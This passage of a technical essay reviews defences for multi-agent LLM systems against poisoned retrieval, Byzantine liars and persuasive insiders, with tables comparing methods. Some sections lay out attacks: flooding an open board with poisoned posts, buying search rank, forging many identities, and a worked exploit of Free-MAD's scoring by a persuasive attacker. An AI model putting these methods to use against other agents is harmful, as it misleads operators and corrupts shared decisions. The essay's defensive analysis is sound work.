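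$$\binom{K-\varepsilon}{n}>\frac{1}{2}\binom{K}{n}$$

This condition is stricter than requiring most passages to be unpoisoned. With ten passages and subsets of three, one poisoned passage leaves 84 of the 120 subsets clean, but two leave only 56, and the condition fails.

On one set of search questions with 20% of the passages poisoned, PRA-RAG held attack success to 1% with 71% accuracy. The proof limits how far an attacker can move the average but doesn't guarantee a true answer. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the proof requires clean and poisoned passages to lie apart in that space. Tan and colleagues defend their condition by arguing that poisoning a large share of a database is too expensive. That is reasonable for a database with an editor, but putting fifteen posts on an open board costs almost nothing.

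Another successor, *ReliabilityRAG* (2025), also uses signs of a document's reliability, such as its search rank. Xiang and colleagues had rejected such information because attackers can manipulate it. The better approach depends on whether the search engine is harder to fool than the agent. A major search engine may be, but on a board where accounts vote posts up, an attacker can buy a high rank.

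### Byzantine agreement

Byzantine agreement is the problem of getting the honest members of a group to reach the same decision even if others lie and tell different members different things. Pease, Shostak and Lamport showed in 1980 that, without signatures, this requires $n \ge 3f+1$, where $n$ is the number of members and $f$ is the number of liars.

Suppose agents A, B, C and D want to tolerate one liar, and A has to report the result of its test.

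1. A sends its result to B, C and D.
2. B, C and D each tell the other two what A sent them.
3. Each of them takes the majority of the three reports it now holds.

If A's test failed and D is the liar, B hears "failed" from A and C and "passed" from D, so it correctly concludes that A reported a failure. C does the same. If A is the liar and sends "passed" to B and C but "failed" to D, the three honest agents relay what they heard. Each then has two reports of "passed" and one of "failed", so all three agree. With only three agents, B might hear "failed" from A and "passed" from C, and couldn't tell which of them was lying.

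The general condition follows similar logic. Because $f$ members may stay silent, an agent must be able to decide from $n-f$ reports. Up to $f$ of those may be false, leaving at least $n-2f$ honest ones. The honest reports must outnumber the false ones, so $n-2f>f$, which means $n>3f$.

The procedure guarantees that honest members agree and, if the sender is honest, that they agree on what it sent. It doesn't guarantee that the message is true. If A honestly reports the result of a test that missed malicious code, the group will agree that the package passed. When A lied in the example, the others agreed on "passed" even though A may have tested nothing.

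The condition also fails when anyone can freely create identities, because $n$ and $f$ count identities, not parties. A group with $h$ honest members can tolerate at most $(h-1)/2$ false ones. With five honest agents, the guarantee holds against two false accounts but not three. Moltbook owners have 88 agents on average, so a group would need 177 honest agents to tolerate one dishonest owner with that many. Signatures stop D from misreporting what A said and can relax the condition, but the attacker can sign for every account it owns.

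Language models also struggle to agree when nobody lies. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) gave each agent in a group a random number from 0 to 50. The agents had no reason to prefer one number over another. They exchanged proposals and reasons for up to 50 rounds, and the game ended early if two thirds of them voted to stop. The group succeeded if all honest agents then held the same number and at least one of them had started with it.

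In 600 games without a Byzantine agent, the groups succeeded only 41.6% of the time. Qwen3 14B succeeded in 67.4% of its games and Qwen3 8B in 15.8%. The success rate fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. Warning the 14B model that malicious agents might be present lowered its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though there were none.

Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones, and report that even one made success collapse. Groups with up to three Byzantine agents satisfied $n \ge 3f+1$, but their failures don't contradict the theorem, because the agents negotiated freely instead of following a procedure like the one above. Most failed games ran out of time, and the agents rarely agreed on an invalid number. The Byzantine agents were told to prevent agreement, so the experiment doesn't measure how easily they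 could have produced a false one. They also couldn't forge identities or send different messages to different members. An operator who wants the classical guarantee should have ordinary software exchange and count the messages, and ask the models only for their answers.

### Prompts and training for independence

Prompts are the easiest defence to add, and their results show the drawbacks of resistance most clearly. Weng and colleagues tested two on BenchForm: one replaced the model's usual system prompt with a description of an independent thinker, and the other asked the model to double-check its answer. They measured an independence rate, the share of correct answers that the model keeps both when previously reliable peers give wrong answers and when previously unreliable peers give right ones.

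| Model | No intervention | Independent persona | Double-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 28.6% | 40.0% | 68.5% |
| Qwen2 72B | 57.6% | 68.6% | little change |

*Independence rates from the results of Weng and colleagues.*

Double-checking also backfired for Qwen when trusted peers began giving wrong answers. Its error rate on questions it could answer alone rose from 30.5% to 45.0%, because on reflection it tended to side with the majority, while Llama's fell from 44.4% to 22.8%. The independent persona also made both models less likely to adopt correct answers from peers. Weng and colleagues correctly count this as reduced conformity, but it is a drawback for a panel meant to catch mistakes.

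Hussain and Nielbo tested six prompts on 23 open models: these two, two more from earlier work, and two of their own. Without any intervention, the models adopted a wrong answer from four unanimous peers on 22.8% of the MMLU questions they had answered correctly alone. The rate was 71.0% on SimpleQA, which asks for short facts without offering options. Across the five prompts that required an immediate answer, receptivity fell roughly linearly as resistance rose. Double-checking, the strongest of the earlier methods, raised resistance on MMLU by 7.9 points but lowered receptivity by 15.3 points.

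This makes sense if such a prompt adds no evidence and can only shift the balance between the model's own answer and its peers' answer. The sixth method told models to reason step by step before answering. On MMLU subjects where the models could reliably derive the answer, it raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. On GPQA and SimpleQA, it raised one and lowered the other, as the other methods did. The package agent can't settle its question by reasoning alone, so it would need a test in place of a derivation.

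Planting a dissenter in the panel sometimes seems to help, for a similar reason. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiments, one correct dissenter against a wrong majority lowered conformity by 7.5 points on MMLU and 16 on SimpleQA. They attribute this to the correct answer the dissenter supplied, not to the break in unanimity. Soffer and colleagues found no such benefit on average, so the effect isn't dependable. A critic who disagrees for the sake of it will probably help even less.

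*Free-MAD* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2025) changes both how agents debate and how the final answer is chosen. Its anti-conformity prompt tells each agent that some agents may be malicious, and to find specific errors in the others' reasoning and not use majority opinion as a reason. The software scores answers from every round instead of holding a vote after the last one, and gives extra credit to an answer that an agent switches to.

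| Debate | Majority vote | Score over all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Usual prompt | 54.1% | 61.4% |
| Anti-conformity prompt | 55.7% | 64.4% |

*Average accuracy after one round of debate on eight test sets, from the results of Cui and colleagues.*

Most of the gain came from the scoring. The anti-conformity prompt added less than two points with a majority vote and three with the score. It also kept weaker models from switching to correct reasoning on one set of mathematics problems. Cui and colleagues say that agents lacking relevant knowledge did better with the usual prompt, but their results after two rounds show no such advantage. Most test sets had only 80 questions, so the smaller differences may be noise.

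The paper's security test cut half the agents off from the others' messages, which can even help by shielding them from mistakes. It didn't test a false majority. Under the paper's scoring rule, each first answer earns 20 points. After one round of debate, an agent that keeps its answer adds 10 points to it, and one that switches takes 12.5 from its old answer and adds 15 to the new one. Suppose three honest agents start out right and one persuasive attacker promotes a wrong answer. If the attacker converts one of them, the right answer wins by 67.5 to 45, where a vote would have been tied. If it converts two, the wrong answer wins by 60 to 45. The rule assumes that agents change their minds for good reasons, so it gives a converted agent more weight than one that keeps its answer. The insider in *Persuasion from Within* was trained to cause such conversions.

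Training can be more effective than a prompt. In *Persuasion from Within*, it restored almost all of the honest agents' accuracy. But rewarding agents for keeping the answer they gave without an attacker could easily teach them to ignore everyone, and the accuracy figures don't show how often the agents accepted a correction when they had been wrong. Developers could measure this by including debates in which the agent is wrong and its peers are right, and reward the agent for changing its answer in those.

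### Choosing between the defences

| Defence | What it can stop | What it assumes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering alone first | Peers shaping the first answer, and unnoticed changes of mind | The agent can form an answer worth keeping | An extra step, and wrong first answers may persist |
| Test or primary document | A false claim, however many voices repeat it | The attacker can't alter the reference, and the result controls the action | Time, access and false alarms |
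| Vote on first answers | Persuasion between members | Few attacker votes and mostly independent errors | No corrections through debate |
| Isolating sources | One source changing how the model reads the others | Useful honest sources outnumber malicious ones | More computation, and facts are harder to combine |
| Byzantine agreement | Liars who tell members different things | Fixed membership, $n \ge 3f+1$, and software that follows the procedure | Many messages, and the agreed answer may be false |
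| Prompts for independence | Some changes of mind under pressure | Attacks are common enough to justify the lost corrections | Rejecting correct peers |
| Training for independence | Attacks similar to those in training | Attackers don't adapt to the trained agent | Training, and possible stubbornness |

Only the second defence works against a majority of any size without first limiting the attacker's numbers or requiring the agent to trust itself more. Unlike the others, it isn't always available, because some claims can't be tested and some tests require more resources than the decision justifies.

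Where an agent has to rely on resistance, Hussain and Nielbo's figures give a rough idea of when it pays. Let $a$ be the share of decisions in which a false majority opposes the agent's right answer, and $b$ the share in which a correct majority opposes its wrong one. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, double-checking helps when

$$0.079\,a>0.153\,b$$

The prompt would do more good than harm only if the agent faced false majorities about twice as often as useful corrections. It would be harmful on balance in a panel of honest and capable colleagues, but could be worthwhile on an open board that attackers have flooded.

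For the package agent, installing malicious code could expose the company's passwords, while passing over a safe package might waste an hour. The operator can therefore have the agent require a test before approving an installation, but pause after a single credible warning. This keeps the agent open to the corrections that matter most. An attacker could exploit it by posting false warnings about good packages, but the harm would mostly be delay, and a test could clear the package.
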